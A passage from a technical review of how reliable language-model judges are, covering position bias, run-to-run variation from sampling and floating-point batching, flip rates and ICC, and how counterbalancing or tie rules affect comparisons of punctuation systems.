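| GLM-5 | February 2026 | 0.052 |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 0.083 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 2025 | 0.002 |
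| Claude Sonnet 4 | May 2025 | 0.008 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 0.045 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | December 2024 | 0.057 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | April 2025 | 0.125 |
| Qwen 3 8B | April 2025 | 0.192 |

Gemini 2.5 Flash's result depended heavily on the test. It passed when the answers were identical but was the second most biased of the 21 judges when they differed. The contrast is larger than it appears from the scores, because a judge that always chose the first answer would score 1 on Soumik's scale but only 0.5 on Norman and colleagues'.

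Several 2026 models did very well, but newer models were not always less biased. GPT-5.4 was more biased than GPT-4o, which is almost two years older. Norman and colleagues switched off reasoning in models that have it built in, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, so these judges might behave differently in normal use. The results don't cover models released after April 2026.

An overall win rate near 0.5 can also hide changes in opposite directions. Norman and colleagues therefore counted how often 16 of the judges changed their verdict when the answers were swapped. The median rate was 9% on MT-Bench and 17% on JudgeBench, a set of harder questions with objectively correct answers. GPT-4o-mini's rate rose from 13% on MT-Bench to 38% on JudgeBench. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were exceptions and changed their verdicts less often on the harder set. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026),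 GPT-4o-mini also chose the first answer on 21 of 29 questions.

Other 2026 studies show how widely judges differ. *The Format is the Filter* (2026) found a small preference for the second slot in a DeepSeek judge and a Qwen judge, while a Nemotron judge strongly favoured the first. In data that Liu and colleagues analysed, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B (January 2025) picked the first response in more than 99% of judgements on swapped pairs. It ranked 17th of 18 judges for sensitivity to quality in a statistical model that ignored position. Its verdicts depend so little on the candidates' content that one can't tell from them whether it recognises good answers.

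A judge can be strongly biased and still give very stable answers. Qwen 3 8B was the most biased judge in Norman and colleagues' study and also the most repeatable, with a test-retest reliability of 0.992. *MEDit-Bench* (2026) reports a similar result for edited videos. Human editors won 55.6% of the comparisons when their video came first and 20.2% when it came second, yet repeated runs in the same order agreed closely. A developer who only repeats the same prompt could mistake this bias for a reliable preference.

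### Lists of three or more

Most research on position bias uses pairs of candidates, but a listwise judge such as MinMo's has more positions to favour. Shi and colleagues tested four judges on lists of three MT-Bench answers, asking for the best answer rather than a full ranking. They showed each list in three orders, so that every candidate appeared once in each position, and counted a judge as consistent on a list only if it picked the same candidate all three times.

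| Judge | Position consistency, pairs | Position consistency, lists of three | Preference fairness, lists of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.76 | 0.68 | 0.18 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.82 | 0.67 | 0.17 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.62 | 0.55 | 0.33 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.70 | 0.34 | −0.05 |

All four judges were less consistent with lists than with pairs, partly because three verdicts have to agree instead of two. A judge that picked at random would be consistent on half of the pairs but only a ninth of the lists. GPT-3.5 Turbo's consistency fell too much for this to be the whole explanation, but GPT-4o's fell so little that longer lists may not have made it a worse judge.

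The fairness scores for lists are harder to interpret. Shi and colleagues counted a preference for any position other than the first as a preference for the last. With three candidates, a preference for either the second or the third therefore raises the score, so positive values don't necessarily mean that the judges favoured the last one. Asking only for the winner also misses changes between second and third place, which would alter the points in an evaluation like MinMo's.

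In *Position Bias Undermines Preference Consistency in Listwise LLM-Based Reranking*, Bito, Ren and He (2026) had three small open models from 2024 (Llama-3.2-3B, Mistral-7B v0.3 and Qwen2.5-7B) produce complete rankings of films and books for users of recommendation systems. The lists had 15, 25 or 50 candidates, and each model ranked every list in 20 random orders. They read each ranking from the probabilities that the model assigned to the candidates' labels instead of sampling an answer, so the same prompt always gave the same ranking. Any difference between a model's rankings of the same list therefore had to come from the order of the candidates.

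They compared the rankings in four ways:

- **Output consistency** is the average Kendall's τ between two rankings of the same list, which is the share of candidate pairs that both rankings put in the same order minus the share that they put in opposite orders. Identical rankings score 1 and unrelated ones about 0.
- **Pairwise instability** measures how much the chance that one candidate outranks another depends on where the two appear in the prompt. It runs from 0 to 1.
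- **Global inconsistency** is the share of pairwise preferences that contradict the single ranking that fits them best.
- **Exposure** is how often a candidate in a given input position reaches the top of the ranking. If position has no effect on average, each of *K* positions should reach the top *k* with probability *k*/*K*.

With 25 candidates and no correction, τ was between 0.58 and 0.70, which means that changing the order reversed 15% to 21% of the candidate pairs. Pairwise instability was between 0.39 and 0.54. To calculate it, Bito and colleagues divided the list into regions such as head, middle and tail, and took the difference between the highest and lowest chance over all combinations of regions. This measure probably exaggerates the problem, because with only 20 orders, many of those chances are based on two or three rankings.

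They also tested three corrections. Combining the rankings from three shuffled orders raised τ to between 0.72 and 0.80. A slower method, which picks the best candidate, removes it, reshuffles the rest and repeats, raised τ to between 0.76 and 0.83. The third, an adaptation of STELLA, measures how the model treats each input position and uses the result to adjust the ranking. In the setting where Bito and colleagues plotted exposure, it was more even with STELLA than with no correction. STELLA also put a relevant item in the top five more often than any other method, but its rankings were by far the least stable, with τ below 0.13 for every model and dataset.

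Exposure is an average over many rankings, so it can be perfectly even while the order decides everything. Suppose a judge picks the best of three sentences, X, Y and Z, in all six possible orders:

| Order in the prompt | Winner | Winner's position |
|---|---|---|
| X, Y, Z | X | first |
| X, Z, Y | X | first |
| Y, X, Z | Z | third |
| Y, Z, X | Z | second |
| Z, X, Y | Y | third |
| Z, Y, X | Y | second |

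Every position and every sentence wins twice, but the winner depends entirely on the order. A check of average exposure finds no bias because each position wins equally often. To detect the effect of order, a developer has to compare the verdicts on the same item across orders instead of only counting how often each position wins.

The size of these effects may not carry over to punctuation, because the models were much smaller than the usual judges and ranking 25 films by a stranger's taste is very different from ranking three versions of a sentence. The distinction between even exposure and stable preferences still applies to any listwise judge.

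### Possible causes

Zheng and colleagues suspected that position bias came from the training data or from the left-to-right design of language models. Later work has mostly investigated the design. In most of these models, a causal mask lets each token (a word or part of a word) use the tokens before it but not those after it. The model can therefore use the first candidate when it processes the second, but not the reverse. Early tokens also influence every later token, and they do so again in each layer.

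*On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (2025) proves, in a mathematical model of attention, that causal masking favours earlier positions and that the effect grows with depth. Its experiments support this and show that relative position encodings, which can make nearby tokens count for more, partly offset the effect. Other parts of the transformer design favour later positions. *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* (2026) cites evidence for both tendencies, and evidence that models use information in the middle of long texts poorly.

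The same mechanism could affect punctuation prompts, even though they are short. *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling* (2026) measured how much each position contributed to predicting the next word in four models. The pattern stayed much the same across texts, even when the researchers scrambled the words, so it must come mainly from the model rather than the content. Predicting the next word is different from judging, but Shi and colleagues cite more direct evidence from researchers who removed position bias by changing the attention mechanism or position encodings of open models.

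There is therefore good evidence that the design of these models makes order matter, but design explains much less well which position a particular judge will favour. The preferences of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4 changed between Shi and colleagues' two benchmarks, even though each model's design stayed the same. Training might explain some of the differences between judges. Soumik credits better instruction tuning for the low bias in newer models, but didn't test that explanation.

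The prompt is another cause, and researchers have tested its effect directly. Renaming the assistants changed Claude-v1's preference, as described above. When Zheng and colleagues asked for a score for each answer instead of a winner, GPT-3.5's consistency rose from 46.2% to 55.0%, but GPT-4's fell from 65.0% to 51.2%. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) reports that the scoring scale can also introduce position bias, because a judge may favour options by their place in the rubric.

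## How much a judge's answer varies from run to run

A judge can rank the same three transcripts differently even when the prompt is unchanged. Part of this variation is deliberate, because language models usually choose their words partly at random. The rest comes from how computers round numbers, and developers using a commercial model have little control over it.

### Sampling and temperature

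A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it gives every possible next token a score (*z*), and a setting called temperature (*T*) controls how strongly the resulting probabilities favour the tokens with the highest scores:

P(token *i*) = e^(*z*ᵢ/*T*) / Σ e^(*z*ⱼ/*T*)

The program then draws the next token at random with these probabilities. Suppose a judge has to name the better of X and Y, and at a temperature of 1 it gives X a 60% chance:

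| Temperature | Judge names X | Judge names Y |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 69% | 31% |
| 0.2 | 88% | 12% |
| 0 | 100% | 0% |

Sampling divides the model's logits by the temperature, which is impossible at temperature zero, so the software takes the most probable token instead (greedy decoding). In principle the judge then names X every time, whether X's probability at temperature 1 is 51% or 99%, so a stable answer doesn't mean that the judge had a clear preference.

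If a judge writes an explanation before ranking, sampling also changes the explanation, which can change the ranking. MinMo's judge returned only the ranks, which reduces this source of variation.

Some newer models don't offer temperature zero. *Beyond Unit Tests* (2026), a study of automatic grading, reports that the GPT-5 models it used required a temperature of at least 1. When each model graded the same 23 students' work five times, GPT-4.1 at temperature zero gave 65% of the students the same score every time, while GPT-5 did so for 13%. The two models differ in other ways too, so temperature may not explain the whole gap.

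### Why temperature zero is not enough

Computers store a model's numbers with a limited number of digits and round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. For example, with three significant digits, 1000 + 4 rounds to 1000, and adding another 4 gives 1000 again. But adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1000 + 8 rounds to 1010.

Such errors are tiny, but they can change which of two almost equally probable tokens the model picks. In an example from *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025), a model answered the same question twice with greedy decoding. In one run, it gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In the other, it gave "have" 46.65% and "know" 46.64%, and the answers differed from that word on.

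Researchers ran four small open models on 12 combinations of graphics processor, number of processors and batch size (how many requests are processed together). With a common 16-bit number format, one reasoning model's accuracy on a set of competition mathematics problems had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points across the combinations. The figure was 1.71 points for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which gives much shorter answers. With 32-bit numbers, both figures fell to practically zero. A judge that reasons at length before it ranks is probably also sensitive to these settings, while a judge that only returns "a:2; b:3; c:1" produces few tokens at which a near tie between possible tokens could change the answer.

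The same prompt sent to the same service can get different answers depending on how busy the server is, as Horace He explains in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), an article from the AI company Thinking Machines. The software adds numbers in a different order for large and small batches, and the batch size depends on how many other people are using the service at that moment. He rejects the common explanation, which Yuan and colleagues also give, that a graphics processor does many calculations in parallel and combines them in an order that varies from run to run. He points out that a processor can multiply the same two matrices 1,000 times and get exactly the same result each time.

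To test this, Thinking Machines asked a large Qwen model the same question about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero, and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 began with the same 102 tokens, after which 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". With software that adds numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical, which is strong evidence for He's explanation. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes the same cause and a similar fix for SGLang, another program for running language models.

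The fix makes the model slower. In a separate speed test, 1,000 short answers took 42 seconds instead of 26. Developers who run an open model themselves can accept the slowdown, but customers of a commercial service depend on what the provider offers.

### Flip rate and intraclass correlation

The flip rate is the share of a judge's verdicts on an item that differ from the most common one. If ten runs give seven votes for A, two for B and one tie, the flip rate is 30%.

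Some researchers instead define the flip rate as the share of pairs of runs that disagree. The ten runs in the example form 45 pairs, of which 22 agree (21 pairs of A votes and one pair of B votes), so the flip rate is 23/45, or 51%. Flip rates from different studies are therefore not always comparable.

Pointwise scores need a different measure, because a change from 8 to 9 matters less than a change from 2 to 9. The intraclass correlation (ICC), which Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, recommend for AI agents, compares the variance between items with the variance within them:

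ICC = variance between items / (variance between items + variance within items)

It is 1 if every run gives an item the same score, and near 0 if repeated scores for one item differ as much as scores for different items. Researchers estimate it in several ways. The version known as ICC(2,1) also counts it as an error if one whole run is stricter than another. With *n* items and *k* runs, and in the form that *When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?* (2025) gives for comparing several judges,

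ICC(2,1) = (MS_items − MS_error) / (MS_items + (*k* − 1) × MS_error + *k* × (MS_runs − MS_error) / *n*)

MS_items is *k* times the variance of the items' average scores, and MS_runs is *n* times the variance of the runs' averages. MS_error measures the variation left after allowing for both. Suppose a judge scores two sets of three transcripts, twice each:

| Transcript | Set 1, run 1 | Set 1, run 2 | Set 2, run 1 | Set 2, run 2 |
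|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 9 | 9 | 8 | 8 |
| Second | 8 | 6 | 8 | 6 |
| Third | 5 | 5 | 6 | 6 |

The judge is equally noisy in both sets. It changes one score by two points in each, and MS_runs and MS_error are both 0.67. The ICC still falls from 0.85 in set 1 to 0.50 in set 2, because MS_items falls from 8 to 2. A low ICC can therefore mean either that the judge is erratic or that the items are nearly equal, as the outputs of good punctuation systems usually are.

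### Fifty trials per question

The most detailed study of repeated judging is Abel Yagubyan's *The Coin Flip Judge?*, which used 29 questions in ten categories, including writing, coding, mathematics and ethics. Each question had one answer from GPT-4o-mini and one from GPT-4o. At a temperature of 1, the default for these models, two judges, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, compared each pair 50 times and also scored each answer 50 times from 1 to 10. Yagubyan repeated the comparisons ten times at temperature 0 and tried a second prompt on ten questions.

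| | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4.1-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Mean flip rate, temperature 1 | 13.3% | 13.9% |
| Median flip rate, temperature 1 | 4% | 6% |
| Highest flip rate, temperature 1 | 46% | 56% |
| Questions with a flip rate above 20% | 8 of 29 | 8 of 29 |
| Mean flip rate, temperature 0 | 2.8% | 7.9% |
| ICC(2,1) of the pointwise scores | 0.58 | 0.77 |
| Majority verdicts that changed with the prompt | 2 of 10 | 3 of 10 |

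The mean flip rate over both judges was 13.6%, but few questions were close to it. In the per-question results, GPT-4o-mini gave the same verdict in all 50 trials on 11 questions and GPT-4.1-mini on 14, though the summary table lists 8 and 10. At the other extreme, 28% of the questions had flip rates above 20%. With so few questions, the means are uncertain, and each judge's 95% interval runs from about 8% to 20%. The highest flip rate was 56%, on a question where the most common verdict, a tie, came up in only 22 of the 50 trials. A rate above 50% is possible because there were three possible verdicts.

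The question-by-question results imply that two trials by GPT-4o-mini would disagree at least 18% of the time. Yagubyan's estimate from the mean flip rate, that about one evaluation in seven would change on a rerun, is too low. The flip rate compares each trial with the most common verdict, but a rerun compares two single trials, and either can differ from that verdict.

Flip rates varied by type of question, and the pattern differed between the two judges. Both had rates below 5% on knowledge and role-play. GPT-4o-mini's rate was 39% on coding and 11% on reasoning, while GPT-4.1-mini's was 22% on coding and 32% on reasoning. Each category had only two to four questions, and the differences between categories were not statistically significant for either judge.

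These figures don't measure run-to-run noise alone, because Yagubyan put the two answers in a random order in each trial. A judge that always chose the first answer would have a flip rate near 50%, even if its verdicts were otherwise consistent. The results at temperature zero suggest that order mattered. GPT-4.1-mini's verdicts changed on only 7 of the 29 questions, but its mean flip rate of 7.9% over all 29 implies an average of about 33% on those seven. If order alone decided a verdict, ten random orders would give an average flip rate of 38%. Yagubyan attributes the flips at temperature zero to rounding and batching, but rounding errors should rarely cause such large swings. Order effects seem more likely to explain most of them, if these trials also used random orders.

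The number of trials also affects the comparison between temperatures. If a judge is equally likely to choose either answer, the expected flip rate is 44% over 50 trials but only 38% over ten, because small samples are more likely to be lopsided by chance. The benefit of temperature zero is therefore slightly smaller than it appears.

The preference for the first position mentioned in the previous section is also doubtful. GPT-4o-mini favoured "answer A" on 21 of the 29 questions, and Yagubyan describes A as the answer that came first. But A is also the name for GPT-4o-mini's own answer, and the order was random. If A always meant GPT-4o-mini's answer, the judge preferred its own answers to GPT-4o's, which could be favouritism or a real difference in quality. This seems more plausible than the other reading, which would require GPT-4o-mini to have chosen whichever answer came first in all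 50 trials on ten questions. Yagubyan acknowledges that self-preference might explain part of the result.

### Noisy scores and different prompts

The pointwise scores were noisy as well. Yagubyan found that 44.7% of their variance lay within questions and the rest between them. The standard deviation within questions was about 0.60 points, so a single score has a 95% margin of error of about 1.2 points, and the difference between two scores has a margin of about 1.7. The two answers' average scores differed by only 0.19 points when GPT-4o-mini judged them and 0.36 when GPT-4.1-mini did, so one score for each answer would be very weak evidence of which was better.

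The 44.7% figure probably overstates the noise. The judges' ICCs imply error shares of 42% and 23%, and a combined figure should fall between them. The 44.7% may be higher because grouping the scores by question counts real differences between each question's two answers as noise. The ICCs are also low partly because nearly all the answers were good. Yagubyan chose closely matched pairs, with average scores of 9.3 and 9.4, and describes the study as a stress test. The study is therefore less representative of ordinary chatbot comparisons, but perhaps more relevant to comparing two good punctuation systems.

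In the prompt test, each judge compared the answers to ten questions 20 times with each of two prompts. The majority verdict changed between prompts in 5 of the 20 combinations of judge and question. Only the second prompt included an instruction to think step by step, so the prompts differed in more than wording, although Yagubyan calls them equivalent in meaning. The test also had no control in which the judges repeated the 20 trials with the same prompt. On a question with a flip rate near 50%, the majority could easily have changed even with the same prompt.

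### Other judges at temperature zero

Both of Yagubyan's judges came from OpenAI. Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, tested four judges from Google and Anthropic, and kept the order of the answers fixed, so order effects could not cause any flips. Each judge ran ten times at temperature zero on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult user prompts, comparing ten models' answers with those of a 2023 version of GPT-4. Two runs disagreed on this share of the comparisons:

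| Judge | Disagreement between runs |
|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.13% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.2% |

On AlpacaEval 2, another set of chatbot prompts, Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate reached 9.7%. All four judges ran on Google's cloud platform, and part of the difference between them could come from how the platform ran each model. Ayyagari didn't isolate the causes. The platform may also have reused some stored answers instead of running the judge again, in which case the true rates are higher than the measured ones.

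As in Yagubyan's study, the noise was concentrated in a few items. Gemini 2.5 Pro changed its verdict at least once on about an eighth of the comparisons. On those, two runs disagreed around 40% of the time. The main reason seems to be that the candidates were close in quality. Claude Haiku 4.5's disagreement rate was 2.9% in a pilot that compared two related Gemini models, more than 20 times its rate in the main test, where the opponent was the old GPT-4. The exact ratio means little because the pilot used a different answer format and only 80 prompts.

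Most of this noise disappeared in the totals. Gemini 2.5 Pro put the same models in the top three and the top five in all ten runs. But for the two Sonnet judges, the models in the top three or top five differed in roughly half of the pairs of runs. *MÖVE* (2026), a German benchmark that repeated GPT-4o-mini's judgements ten times, also found that the averages separated strong models from weak ones, but the uncertainty was about as large as the gap between adjacent models in the ranking.

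Norman and colleagues covered more providers, measuring how well 16 judges agreed with themselves over three to five runs at temperature zero, with stored answers switched off. The average test-retest reliability was 0.943 on MT-Bench and 0.911 on the harder JudgeBench. Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 0.988 to 0.915, while Gemini 3.1 Pro stayed at about 0.98. Run-to-run variation at temperature zero is therefore not limited to OpenAI's models, but it is small for many judges.

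### An earlier study with McDonald's omega

Researchers had worried about repeated judgements before these studies. Schroeder and Wood-Doughty (2024), in *Can You Trust LLM Judgments?*, objected to the practice of setting the temperature to zero and treating the repeatable answer as reliable. They had three small open models each choose the best of five answers to 55 questions, 100 times per question, with the answers in the same order every time. To measure consistency they used McDonald's omega, a statistic from psychological testing:

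ω = (Σλᵢ)² / [(Σλᵢ)² + Σθᵢᵢ + 2Σθᵢⱼ]

Here λᵢ is how strongly run *i* is linked to the judge's underlying preference, θᵢᵢ is the error variance of that run, and θᵢⱼ is the covariance between the errors of two different runs. Omega is 1 when there is no error.

Omega was 1 at temperature zero and between 0.42 and 0.80 at the four higher temperatures. Schroeder and Wood-Doughty considered most of these values worryingly low. Lowering the temperature did not always raise omega. On one set of reasoning questions, the Llama judge's omega fell from 0.71 at temperature 1 to 0.66 at temperature 0.25.

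The omega values are doubtful. If all runs are equally good and their errors are independent, the formula reduces to ω = *nr* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*), where *n* is the number of runs and *r* is the correlation between two single runs. With 100 runs, an omega of 0.80 corresponds to a correlation of only 0.04, which would mean the judge chose almost at random each time. The judges were surely more consistent than that, especially at low temperatures. The problem may be that omega suits numerical scores, while these verdicts were letters from A to E in an arbitrary order. The study's objection to temperature zero is still sound.

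### Speech transcripts and rewritten text

The amount of noise depends heavily on the task. *CoSE-E* (2026), a benchmark for speech that mixes languages, uses a judge to decide whether answers based on a recogniser's transcript match those based on the reference. Three runs of the judge disagreed in at most 0.5% of cases. That low rate may not carry over to ranking two well-punctuated sentences, which is often harder than deciding whether two answers mean the same thing.

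Ratings of style can be much less stable. In *Rating Roulette* (2025), all the judges had low self-agreement when scoring the fluency of summaries, although two were consistent on coherence and factual accuracy. Fluency is probably the closest of these qualities to punctuation. But if most of the summaries were about equally fluent, the agreement statistic would be low for the same reason as the ICC in the second set of transcripts above.

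The measurement of run-to-run variation most relevant to punctuation and ITN comes from *Recording for Eyes, Not Echoing to Ears* (Liu, Deng and colleagues, 2024), a paper from the laboratory that developed MinMo. GPT-4 gave scores from 1 to 10 to speech transcripts that language models had rewritten as formal prose. The same model version scored one set of rewrites three times at a low temperature. The standard deviation over the three runs averaged 0.19 points for faithfulness to the original and 0.11 for formality.

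This is much less variation than the 0.60 points in Yagubyan's study at temperature 1. If scores were whole numbers and every change was a single run differing by one point, the faithfulness score would have changed for about 35% of the texts and the formality score for about 20%. Changes of that size hardly affect an average over hundreds of paragraphs, but one point is enough to reverse the order of two transcripts that differ only by a comma.

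## What shuffling the candidates removes and what it leaves

Repeating the same prompt reduces run-to-run noise but not position bias, because a judge that favours the first candidate does so in every repetition. To reduce the bias, the developer has to change the candidates' order between rounds or between sentences. The remaining bias depends on which orders the developer uses and what they do when two orders give different verdicts.

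### Quality, position and noise

A simple model treats the points that a candidate gets in one round as a sum:

*y*ᵢᵣ = *q*ᵢ + *p*ₖ + *e*ᵢᵣ

Here *y*ᵢᵣ is the number of points candidate *i* receives in round *r*, *q*ᵢ is its quality as the judge perceives it, *p*ₖ is the effect of its position *k* in the prompt, and *e*ᵢᵣ is noise. One can set the position effects to sum to zero, because adding the same bonus to every position would not change the ranking.

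Suppose the position effect is +0.3 points for the first of three positions, 0 for the second and −0.3 for the third. If the prompt always lists system X first and system Z last, X gains 0.6 points on Z, and adding rounds or sentences will not reduce that advantage.

*The Format is the Filter* shows how a fixed order can bias selection. In one test, judges compared every pair of answers to a prompt once, always with the earlier answer in the list in slot A. List order was almost unrelated to quality, so without a position effect, each position in a list of four would have been selected about 25% of the time. The DeepSeek judge selected the last answer 44.6% of the time, and the Nemotron judge selected the first 67.5% of the time.

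A fixed order can also make a biased judge look accurate. CALM, a benchmark for biases in LLM judges, always lists the better answer first, so a judge that favoured the first answer would score well. When Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) reused its data in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, they changed the order to put the better answer first in only half of the items.

### Balanced orders and random orders

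Counterbalancing means choosing the orders so that every candidate appears equally often in every position. Three candidates have six possible orders. The table shows the position effect on each candidate in the example above.

| Order in the prompt | Effect on X | Effect on Y | Effect on Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| X, Y, Z | +0.3 | 0 | −0.3 |
| Y, Z, X | −0.3 | +0.3 | 0 |
| Z, X, Y | 0 | −0.3 | +0.3 |
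| X, Z, Y | +0.3 | −0.3 | 0 |
| Z, Y, X | −0.3 | 0 | +0.3 |
| Y, X, Z | 0 | +0.3 | −0.3 |

Each column adds up to zero over all six orders, so the position effects cancel exactly. They also cancel over the top three rows alone (the rotations of X, Y, Z) and over the bottom three alone (the rotations of X, Z, Y), so either set of three rounds is enough to balance the positions. If the label "a" always goes with the first position, as in MinMo's prompts, the same orders also cancel any preference for the label.

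Random shuffling balances the positions only on average. Let *s*² be the variance of the position effects, that is, the average of their squares. In one random order of *n* candidates, each candidate's position effect has variance *s*². Two candidates can't share a position, so their effects have a negative covariance, −*s*²/(*n* − 1). The difference between the two effects then has variance 2*s*² + 2*s*²/(*n* − 1), and averaging over *R* independently shuffled rounds gives

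variance left by random shuffling = [2*s*² × *n*/(*n* − 1)] / *R*

For *n* = 3 this is 3*s*²/*R*. In the example, *s*² is (0.09 + 0 + 0.09)/3 = 0.06, so the variance is 0.18/*R*. The table gives the square root of this variance, which is the typical error, in points, in the difference between two systems. The last column uses the number of English rows in the copy of the FLEURS test data mentioned earlier.

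| Orders per sentence | One sentence | Average of 100 sentences | Average of 647 sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| One random order | 0.42 | 0.042 | 0.017 |
| Three random orders | 0.24 | 0.024 | 0.010 |
| Six random orders | 0.17 | 0.017 | 0.007 |
| Three rotations, or all six orders | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Random shuffling leaves a sizeable error on a single sentence, even after six rounds. The error almost disappears over hundreds of sentences, even with one round, because X comes first on some and Y on others. So it matters less whether MinMo's developers reshuffled the candidates for every round or only once per sentence. If their test set was about as large as the English part of FLEURS and the position effects were like those in the example, one shuffle per sentence would leave an error of about 0.017 points, well below MinMo's smallest lead of 0.09.

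Exact balance is still useful when the test set is small or the developer wants to know which version of a particular sentence is best. It takes no extra computation if the number of rounds is a multiple of the number of candidates. Neither method removes the noise term, which only more rounds or more sentences can reduce.

### What the rotations do not balance

The three rotations of X, Y, Z put each candidate in each position once, but they don't balance which candidate comes before which. X comes before Y in two of the three orders, directly before it both times, and never comes directly after it.

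This matters if the judge's score for a candidate depends on its neighbour. Suppose X and Y are equally good and Z is clearly worse, and whichever candidate comes directly after Z gets an extra 0.3 points because it looks good by comparison. In the three rotations, X comes directly after Z twice and Y never does, so X ends up 0.2 points ahead on average. Over all six orders, X and Y each come directly after Z twice, so the advantage disappears.

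A developer who can run only three rounds can avoid this problem by using the rotations of X, Y, Z for half the sentences and the rotations of X, Z, Y for the other half. Randomly shuffling the candidates for each sentence and then rotating that order has nearly the same effect.

There is evidence that this problem also matters for longer lists. In *Found in the Middle*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 rank lists of 20 search results in random orders, and recorded how often each model reversed the order of two results. GPT-3.5 reversed pairs near the middle of the list more often than pairs at either end, and GPT-4 reversed pairs near the end more often than pairs near the beginning. The chance that a model reverses two results therefore depends on both of their positions. Rotating a list of 20 puts every result in every position, but two results that start side by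 side stay side by side in 19 of the 20 rotations. For long lists, random orders may be safer than rotations of a single order.

### When the effects do not simply add

A position effect can't always add its full amount, because a candidate that already ranks first gains nothing from a better position. *The Format is the Filter* acknowledges the same limitation for its scale of five verdicts, which runs from +2 ("A much better") to −2 ("B much better"). If the judge's preference for a candidate is 1.5 and its preference for slot A is 0.9, the candidate should score 2.4 in slot A, but the scale stops at 2. With the order swapped, the verdict is −0.6. Half the difference between the two verdicts is then 1.3, which understates the preference.

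Averaging win rates over both orders removes the advantage of coming first, but it can also make a candidate's lead look slightly smaller than it is. Suppose A beats B 90% of the time when A comes first and 50% of the time when A comes second. The average is 70%. On the log-odds scale from the discussion of position bias, the two rates are 2.2 and 0. Their midpoint is 1.1, so the same judge without position bias would choose A 75% of the time.

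The shrinkage gets worse as the bias grows. If a judge would choose A 73% of the time without bias, a very strong preference for the first position might make it choose A 98% of the time when A comes first and 12% when A comes second, an average of 55%. A is still ahead, and in this model averaging over both orders can never put the worse candidate ahead. But the developer needs far more sentences to distinguish 55% from 50% than to distinguish 73% from 50%. At the extreme, a judge that always picks the first candidate gives every system an average of 50%, so counterbalancing removes its bias but still doesn't reveal which system is better.

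### Averaging or declaring a tie

Some researchers don't average the two orders. They count a win only if the same candidate wins in both, and otherwise declare a tie. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026), for example, uses this rule with GPT-5.1 as the judge. If the two calls are independent, a judge that chooses A 90% of the time in one order and 50% in the other gives these results:

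| What happens in the two orders | Chance |
|---|---|
| A wins both | 0.9 × 0.5 = 45% |
| B wins both | 0.1 × 0.5 = 5% |
| Each wins one, so the rule declares a tie | 50% |

If a tie is worth half a win to each candidate, A's score is 45% + 25% = 70%, the same as with averaging. The two methods differ only if the developer treats ties differently. Discarding them would give A 90% of the remaining verdicts, which exaggerates its lead. Counting them as errors would make it look as if the judge picks A, the better candidate, only 45% of the time.

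The rule produces many ties when the judge is sensitive to order. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) swapped the answers in 1,120 pairs and found that the verdict failed to reverse as it should for 25.3% of them with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and 76.2% with Llama 3 8B. The rule would therefore make at least three quarters of Llama 3 8B's results ties, whatever the quality of the answers.

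The rule is useful when two transcripts differ only by an optional comma. A tie is probably the right verdict there, and disagreement between the orders is a reasonable sign that neither transcript is clearly better. But the rule can be misleading about how much swapping helps, as Soumik's swap test shows.

Soumik compared five judges' verdicts with human labels, first with the answers in one order and then in both orders with the tie rule. The test used 400 pairs of answers from MT-Bench and 200 from LLMBar, where one answer in each pair is clearly better but the other is superficially appealing. The table gives the percentage of verdicts that matched the human label.

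| Judge | MT-Bench, one order | MT-Bench, both orders | Change | LLMBar, one order | LLMBar, both orders | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.5 | 68.2 | +4.7 | 80.0 | 78.5 | −1.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 65.0 | 68.0 | +3.0 | 66.5 | 60.0 | −6.5 |
| GPT-4o | 65.0 | 66.5 | +1.5 | 73.4 | 62.3 | −11.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58.0 | 58.8 | +0.8 | 74.0 | 70.0 | −4.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0 | 66.7 | +0.7 | 83.5 | 76.0 | −7.5 |

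Every judge improved on MT-Bench and got worse on LLMBar. Only Gemini 2.5 Flash's improvement was statistically significant, and it was no longer significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. The losses of Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 on LLMBar were still significant after that correction. Soumik advises developers to avoid swapping on data like LLMBar.

But the losses come from the tie rule, as Soumik's explanation implies. One answer is always better in LLMBar, so a tie always counts as an error. Under the tie rule, a judge gets credit only if it picks the better answer in both orders, which can't happen more often than picking it in either order alone. Apart from run-to-run noise, the rule therefore can't raise the score on a test like LLMBar and can only lower it, however good the judge is.

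The figures don't show whether averaging over both orders would have been more accurate than using one. GPT-4o was right on 73.4% of the pairs in one order and on 62.3% in both orders. If its answers in the first order were the same in both parts of the test, its accuracy in the other order could have been anywhere from 62.3% to 88.9%, and its average accuracy over both orders anywhere from about 68% to 81%.

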